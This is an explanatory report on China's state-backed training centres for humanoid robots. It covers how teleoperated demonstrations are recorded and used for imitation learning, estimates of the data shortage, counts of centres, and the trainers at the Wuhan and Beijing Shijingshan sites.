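# China's State Training Centres for Humanoid Robots

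## Why robots need recorded movement, and how many centres China has built

A training centre for humanoid robots is a site where people perform set tasks, usually by steering a robot through them, while cameras and sensors record each movement. Engineers use the recordings to train the AI models that control robots. The Chinese term is 训练场, "training ground". Since 2025 local governments across China have paid for dozens of these centres, and at the end of June 2026 more than 70 were open, including some that companies had built for themselves. The centres contain mock kitchens, shops and production lines, where a robot may fold the same towel or lift the same bottle hundreds of times.

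The centres belong to a field called embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. China already dominates the manufacture of humanoids. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026), the country's more than 140 makers shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about eight in ten worldwide. But Zhu Kai, the general manager of one centre, estimates in The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* that fewer than 5 per cent of the 23,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 can do practical jobs on a production line. Zhu blames a shortage of good real-world data. Zhu has an interest in saying so, because the centre exists to relieve that shortage, but most of the industry agrees.

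### Dancing and tidying up

A dance routine is a fixed sequence, so its designers know in advance where every joint should be at every moment. The stage is flat, and the robot touches nothing but the floor. The hard part is balance, and engineers can train the robot to balance in simulation, where a fall does no damage.

A kitchen has none of these advantages. The cup may be in a different place each time, made of glass or paper, full or empty, or half hidden behind a kettle. The robot has to find it, grip it firmly without crushing it, and adjust if it starts to slip. No programmer can script this sequence in advance, because the right movement depends on what the cameras and fingertip pressure sensors detect at that instant. As a result, Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* reports, money and manufacturing have advanced faster than the robots' abilities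 outside choreographed shows of dancing, boxing and kung fu. China Daily (2026) reported that robots danced and drummed at a technology fair in Fuzhou, while one of the largest crowds gathered around a worker in a virtual-reality headset who was teaching a robot to pick up a paper cup.

Developers of chatbots faced a comparable problem, since nobody can write down all the rules of conversation either. They got round it by training models on examples that already existed. The internet holds some 300 trillion tokens of text (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). That figure appears in *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a report on embodied AI training centres by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The report is the fullest public account of the subject. It is also an insider's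 account, because its contributors include AgiBot and Galbot, two robot makers with their own training centres.

Robots have no such library. A useful record of a hand putting away a cup contains synchronised data on the camera images, the angle and speed of every joint, the twisting force in each joint and the pressure on the fingers. Until recently nobody had a reason to collect this. Videos of people cooking are plentiful, but they don't include how hard the cook held the pan or the joint commands a robot's arm would need to follow the cook's. People have to create the missing records by recording one performance at a time.

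### What a model learns from a cup

Suppose the task is to put a cup on a shelf. In one demonstration, a person called a trainer steers the robot's arm to the cup, closes the hand, lifts the cup, and lets go above the shelf. If the equipment takes 8 readings a second and the job takes ten seconds, the demonstration consists of 80 moments. Each moment pairs an observation (the images and joint positions) with an action (the movement the trainer commanded next).

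In training, the model is given the observation from each pair and predicts the action. A program measures how far the prediction is from what the trainer did, then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over all the recordings. If *o* is the observation, *a* the trainer's action and *π* the model, the goal is to find the version of *π* that minimises the average distance between *π(o)* and *a*. This is called imitation learning. The model learns only from examples of what a person did next, with no explanation of what objects such as shelves are for.

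The method needs so much data largely because small errors build on each other. If an error puts the robot's hand a centimetre to the left of anywhere the trainer's hand ever was, the next guess starts from an unfamiliar position and is a little worse. After a few seconds, the cup may be on the floor. The remedy is to record more demonstrations from more starting points, including slips and recoveries. Even one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data, Zhu told The Standard.

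A model trained only on cups will also be useless with towels. To avoid training a new model for every task, developers now favour the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") and outputs robot movements. They usually build it on a model that has already learned from pictures and text, so it can link the word "cup" to what a cup looks like before it is trained on any robot data. The demonstrations supply information about how to move, which the pictures and text lack.

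Developers have tried two ways of putting movement into a form that a neural network can process. *The Token at the Seam*, an essay on robot learning, describes both through the work of the American company Physical Intelligence. The company's FAST tokenizer compresses a stretch of motion, much as image software compresses a photograph, into a few tokens that the model can handle like words, which makes training up to five times faster. In its π0 model, a separate part of the network turns random noise into a smooth curve for the arm to follow, without using movement tokens. By 2026 many developers combined the two methods. This detail matters to more than engineers because the best-known estimates of the data shortage are measured in tokens.

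### How much data is missing

CAICT starts its estimate with a model of 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the size it thinks might give robots their "ChatGPT moment". It then applies the scaling law for language models, which relates a model's size to the amount of training data it can use, and arrives at 1.1 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb for text. CAICT credits the figure to a post on Substack.

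To turn tokens into robots, the institute supposes that a robot takes 8 control steps a second, that each step amounts to about 3 tokens, and that a robot yields 2 useful hours a day on 300 days a year. The rest is arithmetic:

- One hour of recording gives 8 × 3 × 3,600 = 86,400 tokens.
- One robot gives 86,400 × 2 × 300, or about 51.8 million tokens, in a year.
- At that rate 1.1 trillion tokens take about 21,200 robots one year.

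The total needed is about 12.7 million hours of recordings. CAICT estimates that the world now has between a few hundred thousand and a million hours of high-quality real-world data, so by this estimate the need is at least twelve times the current supply.

A much gloomier industry estimate, quoted by Reuters, is that robots need 100 million hours of good data, 200 times the 500,000 hours available. At CAICT's rate of 600 hours per robot per year, recording 100 million hours would take about 167,000 robots one year. That is more than ten times the number of humanoids China shipped in 2025.

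The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, so neither inspires much confidence. Both rest on an analogy with language models, and modest changes to the assumptions change the results greatly. CAICT, for example, assumes a model with 55 billion parameters. Most leading robot models have between 5 and 14 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Where Does a Robot Think?*, because they have to run fast on hardware that a robot can carry. With 5 billion parameters, CAICT's calculation gives a requirement of about 1.2 million hours, close to the top of the range that CAICT thinks the world already has. With 14 billion, it gives about 3.2 million.

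Token counts are also an unreliable measure of how much movement data robots need. Some robots move in steps of a fiftieth of a second. At 3 tokens a step, recording 50 times a second instead of 8 would cut the requirement from 12.7 million hours to about 2 million, but the extra tokens would show the same hand approaching the same cup. A trillion tokens of text cover an enormous range of subjects, while the same number of movement tokens could, in principle, come almost entirely from handling towels. The estimates are therefore best read as showing that the gap is large, probably tens of times the present stock, rather than as the amount of data that would be enough.

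Even the total amount of existing data is a guess. The investment firm Bessemer estimates that the world has around 300,000 hours of usable robot-manipulation data, according to a blog post by Peike Li. But CAICT reports that a single American company, Generalist AI, trained its GEN-1 model of April 2026 on more than 500,000 hours of real-world data. The two figures are very likely based on different definitions of usable data, and any total is out of date within months because the field moves so fast.

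GEN-1 is also some of the better evidence that the analogy with language models holds. With its predecessor, GEN-0, Generalist AI had found a power law, a regular mathematical relation, between the amount of broad early training data and the model's average success on tasks it learned afterwards. GEN-1 had nearly twice as much data, and it succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts on average at jobs such as folding T-shirts, folding boxes and packing phones. More data plainly helps with jobs like these, but it is not yet known whether enough of it would produce a robot that can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. One researcher told Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World that the idea is not crazy, "just very unproven".

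Collecting the data is also slow. Physical Intelligence took a year to collect the roughly 10,000 hours used to train π0, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* in the robotics newsletter It Can Think, which considers how to reach a target of 2 trillion tokens. Jim Fan of the chipmaker Nvidia often points out that a robot can collect data for at most 24 hours a day, and that a person has to control it the whole time. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, says in SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) that China's centres will need time to collect enough data, even with hundreds of people at work.

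China's approach is to use a great many people and robots at once. CAICT expects the centres already open to record about ten million hours in 2026 alone, which would fill most of the 12.7-million-hour gap it estimates if all of them were usable. But it warns that recordings must be cleaned, aligned, labelled and checked before developers can train on them, and that a large share is not yet ready. After such a year, the remaining shortage would be more of good, varied recordings than of hours.

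### How the building began

Robots could in principle gather their own data on the job, but hardly anyone will employ a robot that has not yet learned the work. Factory lines tolerate few mistakes, and families have to consider their privacy and the risk of breakages. CAICT presents training centres as the solution, since a robot there can repeatedly drop cups without stopping production or breaking a customer's belongings. Developers widely use simulated data, which are cheaper, but CAICT treats them as a supplement to physical contact with real objects.

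Companies moved first, with AgiBot and other robot makers setting up their own large sites in 2024 to collect data for their products. In January 2025 the Kylin training centre opened in Shanghai with government guidance. It was the first in China to train humanoids of different makes side by side. Beijing's first centre opened in April. Beijing Municipal Government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025) describes how Shijingshan District provided premises, money and help with finding tasks, while a company, Ruiqing (Beijing) Robotics, brought the equipment and staff. Many other places have made some version of this arrangement.

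Between 2024 and June 2026, governments in 18 of China's provincial-level regions issued more than 40 documents that support training centres with funds and other resources, according to CAICT. These governments wanted the data, but they also wanted to attract robot makers, parts suppliers and data firms, and a centre gives a city something to offer them. CAICT describes local governments using industrial funds, business parks and access to workplaces for the same purpose. SiliconANGLE, drawing on Rest of World's reporting, traces the approach to China's experience with electric cars, where state support helped to build an industry, and contrasts it with an American robotics sector that runs mainly on venture capital.

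Ministries in Beijing backed the training centres after provinces, cities and companies had already started building them. By January 2026, dozens of centres were open or on the way. That month, the industry ministry and seven other departments published a plan for AI in manufacturing that called for humanoid training centres and for pilot bases, where companies test products before mass production. The national planning commission also asked for pilot bases that work with the training centres, and the National Data Administration asked for better industry datasets. A further order, in June 2026, concerns training in real workplaces.

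### How many centres there are

China has no public register of training centres, and published totals range from 30 to well over 100. Bloomberg also gave a figure in July 2026, and a trade body, the China Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, compiled a list from public information. The list appears in CNMRA's *In the embodied intelligence industry, data is becoming the new “oil”*.

| Source | Date of count | Total | What it includes |
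|---|---|---|---|
| The Standard | End of 2025 | At least 30 | Data-collection sites in major cities and elsewhere |
| Rest of World, through SiliconANGLE | Around the end of 2025 | Over 40, about 24 of them operating | State-funded centres, open or not |
| Industry alliance, through CNMRA | Undated | Over 50 | Government, company and college sites, built or under construction |
| Bloomberg | July 2026 | 64 open | Centres that local authorities opened |
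| CAICT | End of June 2026 | Over 70 open, 46 more under construction or planned | Government-backed and company sites |

The most widely repeated figure is 40 centres, with 24 in operation. It appeared in English-language articles about "robot schools" in March 2026, including El.kz's *China opens ‘robot schools’ to train humanoids for factory and logistics work* (2026) and eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks*. El.kz took the figure from the website Interesting Engineering. According to humanoid.guide's *China Expands Robot Schools for Humanoid Training and Data Drive*, the coverage originated with a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz.

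The number is older than that, however. On 8 January SiliconANGLE had already reported "more than 40" centres, about two dozen of them in full operation, citing Rest of World. The January and March articles also share examples. Both describe a very large centre with 16 kinds of training, including car assembly and elderly care, but SiliconANGLE places it in Beijing and El.kz in Shijiazhuang, some 300 kilometres away. Both describe a centre in Hubei where about 100 workers iron clothes and wipe tables, but the workers are people in SiliconANGLE's article and robots in El.kz's. Most likely, the articles repeat a single count made at the end of 2025, with errors introduced in the retelling. The March stories do not confirm that count. Neither article lists the 40 centres, and it remains unclear where Rest of World got the figure.

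If Rest of World and Bloomberg mean the same thing by a state centre, the number in operation grew from about 24 to 64 in roughly half a year. Completion of the earlier projects cannot explain all of that growth, because even if all of the first forty-odd centres had opened on time, at least fifteen or so of Bloomberg's 64 would have to be newer or missing from the earlier count. CAICT found that most centres in the country were less than a year old in mid-2026, which fits a real surge and not just a change of definition.

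Subtracting Bloomberg's 64 from CAICT's 70-odd does not give a reliable count of private centres. CAICT classes a centre as government-led if the authorities provide premises, money or policy support, so a robot maker that runs its own site in a subsidised building could reasonably count as either kind. Several of CAICT's examples are company sites, including AgiBot's in Shanghai, Galbot's in Suzhou, the sensor maker PaXini's in Tianjin, and one belonging to the online retailer JD.com. CAICT's wider total is the better guide to how much recording capacity China has, but no count shows clearly how much of it the state has paid for.

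CAICT's count of 46 centres still to come combines those under construction with those being planned, and some of the planned ones may never be built. The institute also expects some existing centres to struggle to cover their costs and to narrow their services.

The centres are concentrated where the robot industry is. Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says* (2026) reports CAICT's count, in which Zhejiang leads with 14 open centres, followed by Shandong, Jiangsu, Guangdong and Beijing with 8 each. Those five regions hold 46, nearly two thirds of the total. Most centres are in three industrial belts: around Shanghai and its neighbouring provinces, around Beijing and Tianjin, and in the Pearl River Delta in the south. Although it has 8 centres, Shandong lies outside these belts, on the coast between the first two.

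Policy seems to matter as well as industry. CAICT names 18 provincial-level regions with centres open or under construction and 18 whose governments have issued supporting documents. Seventeen regions are on both lists. The exceptions are Heilongjiang, in the far north-east, which has a policy but no listed centre, and Jiangxi, in the south-east, which has centres but no listed policy. So much overlap is hard to put down to chance, even though neither list is complete. CAICT says its count of centres is incomplete, and elsewhere it mentions building in Liaoning and Shanxi, which are on neither list.

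The centres have spread beyond the provincial capitals and richest cities, where Chinese AI companies usually cluster, to third-, fourth- and even fifth-tier towns. Rent and data collection cost less there, and factories, warehouses and shops are close by. Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, has electronics plants, mould makers, furniture workshops and logistics depots that centres can copy. It has partnered with the cloud division of the internet company Baidu to develop a data-collection site.

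## Wuhan: how a trainer teaches a robot by remote control

The Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan, in central China, is one of the country's biggest training centres. It has more than 20 mock settings, including hospitals, supermarkets, kitchens and offices. Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026) describes one of its trainers, 23-year-old Chen Wenhai, who wears a virtual-reality headset and a motion-capture suit while a robot of similar height stands beside him. When Chen closes his hand, the robot's five fingers curl. When he goes through the motions of making coffee, the robot grinds the beans, lifts a cup and pours hot water to make an Americano.

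Press accounts of the centre describe the equipment but not the software that links Chen's hand to the robot's. Two American teams have published detailed accounts of their own systems, both for humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree. The main steps are much the same wherever a person steers a robot with a headset. In *Humanoid Everyday*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) recorded 260 tasks, from handling cloth to using tools. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) had people steer a robot on a building site.

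### From the trainer's hand to the robot's

Chen can look at the robot next to him, but many trainers see the scene through the robot's cameras. On the building site, a pair of cameras on a motorised neck sent live images to the operator's headset, and the neck turned with the operator's head. The model will later have only the camera images to work from, so demonstrations are better when the trainer cannot rely on anything the cameras miss, such as a handle on the far side of a cup.

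The drawback of the headset is that the wearer can feel sick if the picture lags behind their head movements. *Deep Imitation Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks from Virtual Reality Teleoperation* (2017), an early work on the method, avoided this by rebuilding the scene as a cloud of coloured 3D points, which the headset could redraw at once from any angle. The system in *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) sends no camera picture to the headset, and the operator watches a monitor instead. Even with a good picture, operating the robot takes getting used to. For WIRED's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*, the journalist Will Knight tried using a robot to pick boxes of medicine off a shelf at IO-AI Tech, a company in Shenzhen. He found it disorienting at first because the robot's movements differed slightly from his own, but he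 soon adapted.

While the trainer moves, the equipment measures each hand's position with three numbers and its orientation with three more. The hand controllers in the 2017 system supplied these measurements 90 times a second.

These numbers describe a human hand, but the robot's motors need joint angles. The robot's arms may be shorter than the trainer's, and its hands may have fewer fingers. Engineers call the translation from one body to the other retargeting. For the arms, the main problem is inverse kinematics, or finding joint angles that put the hand in a given place.

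A flat arm with two joints, like a desk lamp, shows how this works. Let the upper arm have length *a* and the forearm length *b*, and let the target be a distance *x* in front of the shoulder and *y* above it. If the elbow bends by an angle *θ* from straight, then

cos *θ* = (*x*² + *y*² − *a*² − *b*²) / 2*ab*

If both parts of the arm are 30 centimetres long, and the target is 30 centimetres in front of the shoulder and 30 above it, then *x*² + *y*² and *a*² + *b*² are both 1,800. The cosine is zero, so the elbow bends by a right angle. Two postures reach the target. The upper arm can point forwards with the forearm straight up, or the upper arm can point straight up with the forearm forwards. The software normally picks the posture closer to the arm's current one, since a sudden switch would swing the elbow across the counter.

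Some targets have no solution because the robot's arm is too short. If the trainer's arm is 70 centimetres long and reaches 65 centimetres straight ahead, the formula for the robot's 60-centimetre arm gives a cosine of about 1.35, and no angle has a cosine above 1. One remedy is to shrink all the trainer's movements by the ratio of the two arm lengths. The target then moves in to about 56 centimetres, which the robot can reach with its elbow bent by 44 degrees. This leaves the robot's hand about nine centimetres short of the trainer's, and the trainer has to allow for the difference by eye.

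A humanoid's arm usually has seven joints, so its elbow can take infinitely many positions while the hand stays still. The formula is then no longer enough, so the software searches for a good set of joint angles. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks for humanoids, includes a program that repeats this search as the operator's hands move, converting each hand's position into targets for the arm's seven joints.

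Finger movements need their own retargeting. Zhao and colleagues used one robot with three-fingered hands and another with a different type of hand, so they had to convert the same human grip into two different sets of commands. At IO-AI Tech, Knight used one glove to move ten robot hands from ten companies at once.

The legs are harder still, because a robot's weight is distributed differently from a person's, and it may fall over if it copies a person's lean exactly. IO-AI Tech therefore lets its robots make some of their own balancing movements. The building-site system didn't copy the operator's legs at all. The operator sat in a chair and pressed foot pedals to make the robot walk, turn or squat, and a separate program worked out the steps.

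All this has to happen quickly, because the trainer watches the result and corrects it. Zhao and colleagues found that Unitree's software ran its tasks one after another, so the robot responded about half a second late. They rewrote it to run the calculations, motor commands and recording at the same time. This cut the delay to two thousandths of a second and halved the time needed to collect the data.

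### What the computer stores

The computer records data as the robot moves. Zhao and colleagues stored a set of readings 30 times a second. Each set includes a colour image, a depth image that gives the distance to every surface, a laser scan, the joint positions and the commands to the joints. One of the robots also had touch sensors in its hands. A written description of the task accompanies the recording. In Wuhan the equipment records the positions, speeds and torques (twisting forces) of the robot's parts alongside the video, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026).

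The readings have to be timed by the same clock. Suppose the hand approaches a cup at 20 centimetres a second and the images reach the file half a second late. The file then pairs the command to close the fingers with an image of the hand still ten centimetres from the cup, and a model trained on many such files would close its hand before reaching the cup.

The file contains both the commanded joint angles and the measured ones, which can differ. When a trainer makes the robot press down to wipe a table, the commanded position is slightly below the surface, while the measured position stops at the surface. The gap roughly shows how hard the robot pressed, even if it has no touch sensors.

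After that, rows of employees at the Wuhan centre label every few seconds of video with phrases such as "extend arm", and reviewers throw out faulty recordings.

### Controllers, suits and frames

*00后在“机器人幼儿园”带娃* (Zhu, 2025), a feature in the provincial newspaper Hubei Daily, describes one trainer at the Wuhan centre in a black motion-capture suit making a robot dance, others in VR headsets, and another in exoskeleton gloves. Each device captures only part of what the trainer's body does.

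A VR controller is the simplest control device. It tracks where the hand is and has a trigger for the grip, and its thumbsticks can steer a walking or wheeled robot. But it doesn't track the elbow or individual fingers, so it suits a robot with pincers better than one with five-fingered hands.

Cameras on the headset can follow bare fingers instead. But they track poorly when one hand hides the other, which can make the grip unreliable. When Ali Pour and colleagues used this method to paint with a roller, two operators succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, and most failures came from a poor grip on the handle.

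A suit with sensor gloves does not depend on a camera's view. *Empowering Robot Teleoperation* (2025) recorded the same movements with such a suit and with a camera system. The suit gave a fuller and more accurate record with less delay, although some readings went missing. The camera system sometimes confused a half-turn one way with a half-turn the other. Both give the same posture, but the recorded angles differ by a full turn, and a motor following such a jump could damage itself. The paper compared one suit with one camera system, so it is weak evidence about suits in general. A suit also doesn't guarantee fine finger control. *Teleopit* (2026) notes that TWIST2, a leading system for steering a robot's whole body, treats the robot's hands as simple grippers that are either open or closed.

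Trainers can also wear frames, or exoskeletons, with rigid links and joints that correspond to the robot's. The robot copies each joint angle directly, so there is no need for inverse kinematics and the elbow's position is unambiguous. *EgoVerse* (2026) used VR controllers for one pair of robot arms and a 3D-printed device with this one-to-one joint mapping for another. However, a frame has to match a particular robot body. A centre that buys a robot with different joints may need new frames, while a VR controller needs only new software.

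There is little good evidence on which device is best. *Pixel* (2026) compared three ways of steering a two-armed robot on a moving base. Participants liked VR controllers with joysticks best, and the paper concluded that these offered the best balance of comfort and speed. Average times ranged from 35 to 52 seconds on one task and from 29 to 37 on another, so the choice of device makes a moderate difference. Participants were much faster when they wore sensors and did the job with their own hands, the method used at sites such as the one in Suqian. Results might differ for a humanoid with legs and fingers. *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) points out that the device affects how tired people get and the number and quality of the demonstrations they produce.

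With nearly all of this equipment, the trainer's biggest loss is the sense of touch. A person pouring from a kettle feels its weight shift and can tell at once if the handle slips. Most trainers have to judge this by eye, which is probably one reason steering is so slow. On the building site, carrying a tool four metres to a bin took 4 seconds by hand and 72 by robot. Painting took 47 seconds by hand and 149 by robot. The paper attributes the greater slowdown in the carrying task to walking and repositioning, so the lack of touch is far from the whole explanation. It lists touch feedback for the operator as a next addition.

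The file may contain touch data even when the trainer felt nothing. At a centre in Zigong, in the south-western province of Sichuan, the robots have pressure sensors in their fingertips and torque sensors in their joints, according to the trade site All About Industries. But a trainer who could only see the cup loosened the grip because it buckled, without using the pressure reading. A model may therefore learn less from the pressure readings than their presence in the file would suggest.

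Gloves that pass touch back to the wearer would help. Knight used them at IO-AI Tech to feel a ball in a robot's hand. The Wuhan centre has also tried to improve how touch is recorded, agreeing in September 2025 with a local company and an industry alliance to set up a centre for touch data, with ten mock settings and thousands of objects such as drinks bottles and gauze. The alliance's secretary-general explained in China Daily's *OVC launches first humanoid robot tactile training center* (2025) that touch data from varied settings are scarce and that companies measure touch by different standards.

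### Why one action takes a thousand recordings

Zhao Zhilong, a trainer at the Wuhan centre, steers a robot as it carries two drinks on a tray to a customer. He told the Hubei Daily that this takes a month of practice at several hundred runs a day. At 300 runs a day over 22 working days, that is 6,600 runs. Xinhua reports that even simple motions take hundreds or thousands of repetitions. Our China Story's *Robot Trainer*, an explainer from a Hong Kong website, puts the number at thousands or tens of thousands for each set of actions.

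Identical repetitions would be of little use. If the cup always stands on the same spot, a model can predict the trainer's next movement from the position of the arm alone and ignore the picture. It will do very well on the training data, but if someone moves the cup five centimetres, the robot will reach for the old spot. If the cup's position varies during training, the model has to use the picture, because nothing else reliably shows where the hand should go.

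Zhao and colleagues saw this failure when they trained seven existing types of model on their recordings and tried each ten times on seven tasks. One type, called ACT, tended to replay the recorded movements mechanically when the scene changed. Even π0.5, a much larger model already trained on other data, tended to follow recorded paths without adjusting to what the cameras showed. The team had only about 40 demonstrations of each task, very few by Wuhan's standards, but it also blamed the design of some of the models.

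Trainers therefore keep changing the scene. *Domestic reboot* (Hou, 2026) reports that trainers at the Shijingshan centre in Beijing adjust the lighting, put obstacles in front of the cup or change what is in it. In Wuhan's mock kitchen, the right grip depends on which way the knives, bowls and seasoning jars are facing. Ten positions, five cups, three kinds of lighting and an obstacle that may or may not be there make 300 arrangements. Three runs at each make 900, all for the single task of picking up a cup. Repeating each arrangement a few times is useful because no trainer moves exactly the same way twice, and the model can learn what the runs have in common.

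Our China Story advises trainers to complete each movement in one go, because constant small corrections make the recording harder to label. A model trained on the recording will also copy the trainer's hesitations.

People at the centres disagree about what to do with mistakes. *China is spending big on training*, The Economist's account of a visit to Wuhan in 2026, reports that most unusable recordings are spoiled by errors, which engineers don't want robots to learn. But Wang Qiang, the director of the Beijing centre, told Hou that recordings of dropped cups are vital, because robots must also learn what is wrong. Both can be right. If a recording of a dropped cup isn't labelled as a failure, a robot trained by plain imitation learns to drop cups. If it is labelled, engineers can use it to train a model to recognise failure. And if the trainer picks the cup up again, the second half of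 the recording is a good demonstration of how to recover.

### How much the Wuhan centre produces

Published figures for the centre seem to contradict each other. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) has the latest figures and reports output in data entries, a unit many Chinese centres use although it has no standard length.

| Source | Date | Floor area | Staff | Robots | Daily output |
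|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | December 2025 | Over 7,000 m² in use | Over 30 trainers | Over 100 | Not given |
| Emirates247 | March 2026 | Up to 12,000 m² | 70 trainers | 46 | About 100 usable hours |
| Xinhua | November 2026 | Training field of over 3,000 m² | 40 trainers | Not given | Over 20,000 usable data entries |
| Our China Story | Undated | Not given | 90 data collectors, 30 reviewers, 15 managers | Not given | Not given |

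The three reported areas probably cover different parts of the same site. Emirates247 gives the size of the whole facility, which cost 200 million yuan ($29 million). The Hubei Daily's figure is for the space in use at the end of 2025, which included zones for movement training, data collection and trying out applications. Xinhua's figure covers only the training field.

The differences in staff are harder to explain. The centre's trainers do not all have the same employer. Chen works for a company called Hubei Optics Valley Dongzhi Embodied Intelligence Technology, and some of the others are college students on placements, so a count of one company's staff would be smaller than a count of everyone steering a robot. Staffing may also have changed. The robot figures may differ for a similar reason, since the 46 are those that one manager, Zhang Jia, oversees, while The Economist and the Hubei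 Daily put the centre's total at up to about 100. According to *First domestic robot training base opens in China's Wuhan* (Liu and Wang, 2025), the software company Motphys opened a separate training base in Wuhan in November 2025. Employees there work with simulated scenes, and its figures should not be combined with those of the Hubei centre.

Xinhua's November figures of 20,000 data entries a day from 40 trainers work out to 500 per trainer, or about one a minute over an eight-hour shift. But Xinhua reported in March that only about three and a half of Chen's eight hours yielded usable data, with corrections and repeated trials taking up the rest. The Economist gives three hours in eight for the robot at the café station. If the 500 entries have to fit into the usable time, they last an average of about 25 seconds each over three and a half hours, or 22 seconds over three.

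That is long enough to put a bottle on a shelf, but not to make a cup of coffee. Recordings elsewhere are similar in length. The 1,200 demonstrations in BiGym 2.0 had a median length of 14 seconds and ranged from 3 seconds to nearly a minute and a half. Those in Humanoid Everyday averaged about ten seconds. So Wuhan's daily total is plausible if most entries are single, short actions. A task like making coffee may be counted as several entries, which is one reason the number of entries is a poor measure of what a robot could learn from them.

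Hours are a better measure. Zhang Jia's 46 robots produced about 100 usable hours a day, or 2.2 hours per robot, close to the 2 hours that CAICT assumed in its estimate of the data shortage. Over 300 working days a year, the 46 robots would produce about 30,000 hours.

The same figure also casts doubt on CAICT's forecast that China's open centres would record about ten million hours in 2026. That is an average of over 140,000 hours for each of some 70 centres. Zhang's 46 robots would produce only about 110,000 hours even if they all recorded throughout every eight-hour shift without error. A centre with 100 robots could reach the average only if each recorded for nearly five hours a day, and few centres are as large as Wuhan's. Either the forecast is too high or it includes a lot of material that did not come from people steering robots.

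### The people in the headsets

The trainers in Wuhan are just over 20 on average, and most come from vocational colleges or practical degree courses. Zhang Yusong, a trainer in Beijing, told Hou that the job does not require much education, although stamina and a background in mechanics or computing help. A newcomer can work alone after a day or two and becomes fully competent in about a month. Delicate tasks take longer to learn. Qu Qiongbin joined the Wuhan centre from a vocational college in April 2025 and began by picking things up and putting them down. By December, Qu could guide a robot to fold blankets and make coffee.

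Eight-hour shifts are usual in Wuhan and Beijing. AgiBot's site in Shanghai ran 17 hours a day in 2025, with about 200 operators for 100 robots, according to Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing* (2025). Those numbers suggest two shifts.

Rest of World interviewed workers at a robotics company in Shanghai for a January 2026 report, which SiliconANGLE summarised. The company employs hundreds of young people, who wear headsets and exoskeletons while they fold clothes, stack blocks or open and close a microwave door hundreds of times. "We call ourselves cyber-laborers," said a 20-year-old computer science student who worked there part-time. He or she called the job "a fine gig, though it's a bit boring".

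The work is also tiring. Luo Fudi, a former art teacher who trains robots full-time in Beijing, described it to a reporter as eight hours of the same movements. "The robot doesn't know what fatigue is, but I do," Luo joked. How tiring it is depends partly on the equipment. In Shenzhen, Knight watched a worker in a headset and body sensors march around a mock apartment, then go through the motions of taking a shirt off its hanger and folding it, while a small robot copied every move. Ali Pour and colleagues note that many systems of this kind require operators to walk as far as the robot walks and squat whenever it squats. Their own system has foot pedals meant to spare operators that effort. The robots also needed breaks, because their motors overheated in long sessions.

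Neither Xinhua nor the Hubei Daily mentions wages. The nearest published figure is for people who record their own chores with sensors and no robot. The Standard reports that companies advertise about 20 yuan (under $3) an hour, or 200 yuan a day, for this work. If robot trainers earned the same hourly rate and three hours in every eight were useful, each useful hour would take 2.7 hours of a trainer's time and cost about 53 yuan in wages. That would be a small part of the total, which an HSBC analyst estimates at 500 to 700 yuan an hour for training by remote control.

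Many trainers value the work. Qu found it dull at first but came to enjoy the variety of the mock rooms, and compared seeing a robot get a movement right to a teacher's satisfaction when a pupil improves. Shen Yinghe, a student on a placement in Wuhan, was working with a roommate to teach a robot to pick up parcels, and after a little over a month hoped to stay on after graduating. Chen wants to be a good teacher so that robots will one day work in more homes. They were all speaking to state media about a state-supported project, so their remarks should be treated with some caution. But they are fairly close to those of the student in Shanghai, who found the job boring but fine.

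The occupation is still taking shape. China added "artificial intelligence trainer" to its official list of professions in 2020, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026). The role then consisted of labelling data, improving algorithms and maintaining systems, and steering robots came later. The recruitment site Zhaopin found five times as many job advertisements in the humanoid industry in the first five months of 2025 as a year earlier, and the number of applicants grew almost as fast. One of IO-AI Tech's founders told Knight that some vocational schools have begun to teach robot teleoperation.

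## Beijing Shijingshan: turning recordings into usable data

Zhu Kai runs a training centre in Shijingshan, a district in the west of Beijing. He estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of new humanoids can do practical jobs on a production line. Articles worldwide about Chinese robots cite two of the centre's figures, six million data entries a year and a success rate of 95 per cent. The usefulness of these figures depends largely on what happens to a recording after the trainer takes off the headset.

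### What the district and the companies bring

The first phase opened in April 2025 in Shougang Park, a former steelworks. It had about 3,000 square metres of space and over 100 robots. According to Beijing Municipal Government, the robots assembled parts, cleaned bathrooms, arranged bed sheets and picked tomatoes on mock balconies. The district housed and funded the centre, and the company Ruiqing equipped and staffed it. RealMan, a maker of robot arms, was the core provider of technology and equipment, according to Electronics360's *RealMan launches Humanoid Robotics Data Training Center to deliver high-quality data worldwide* (2025). Zhu says this phase collected basic data with desktop robots, so many of the robots were probably arms fixed to a bench rather than humanoids.

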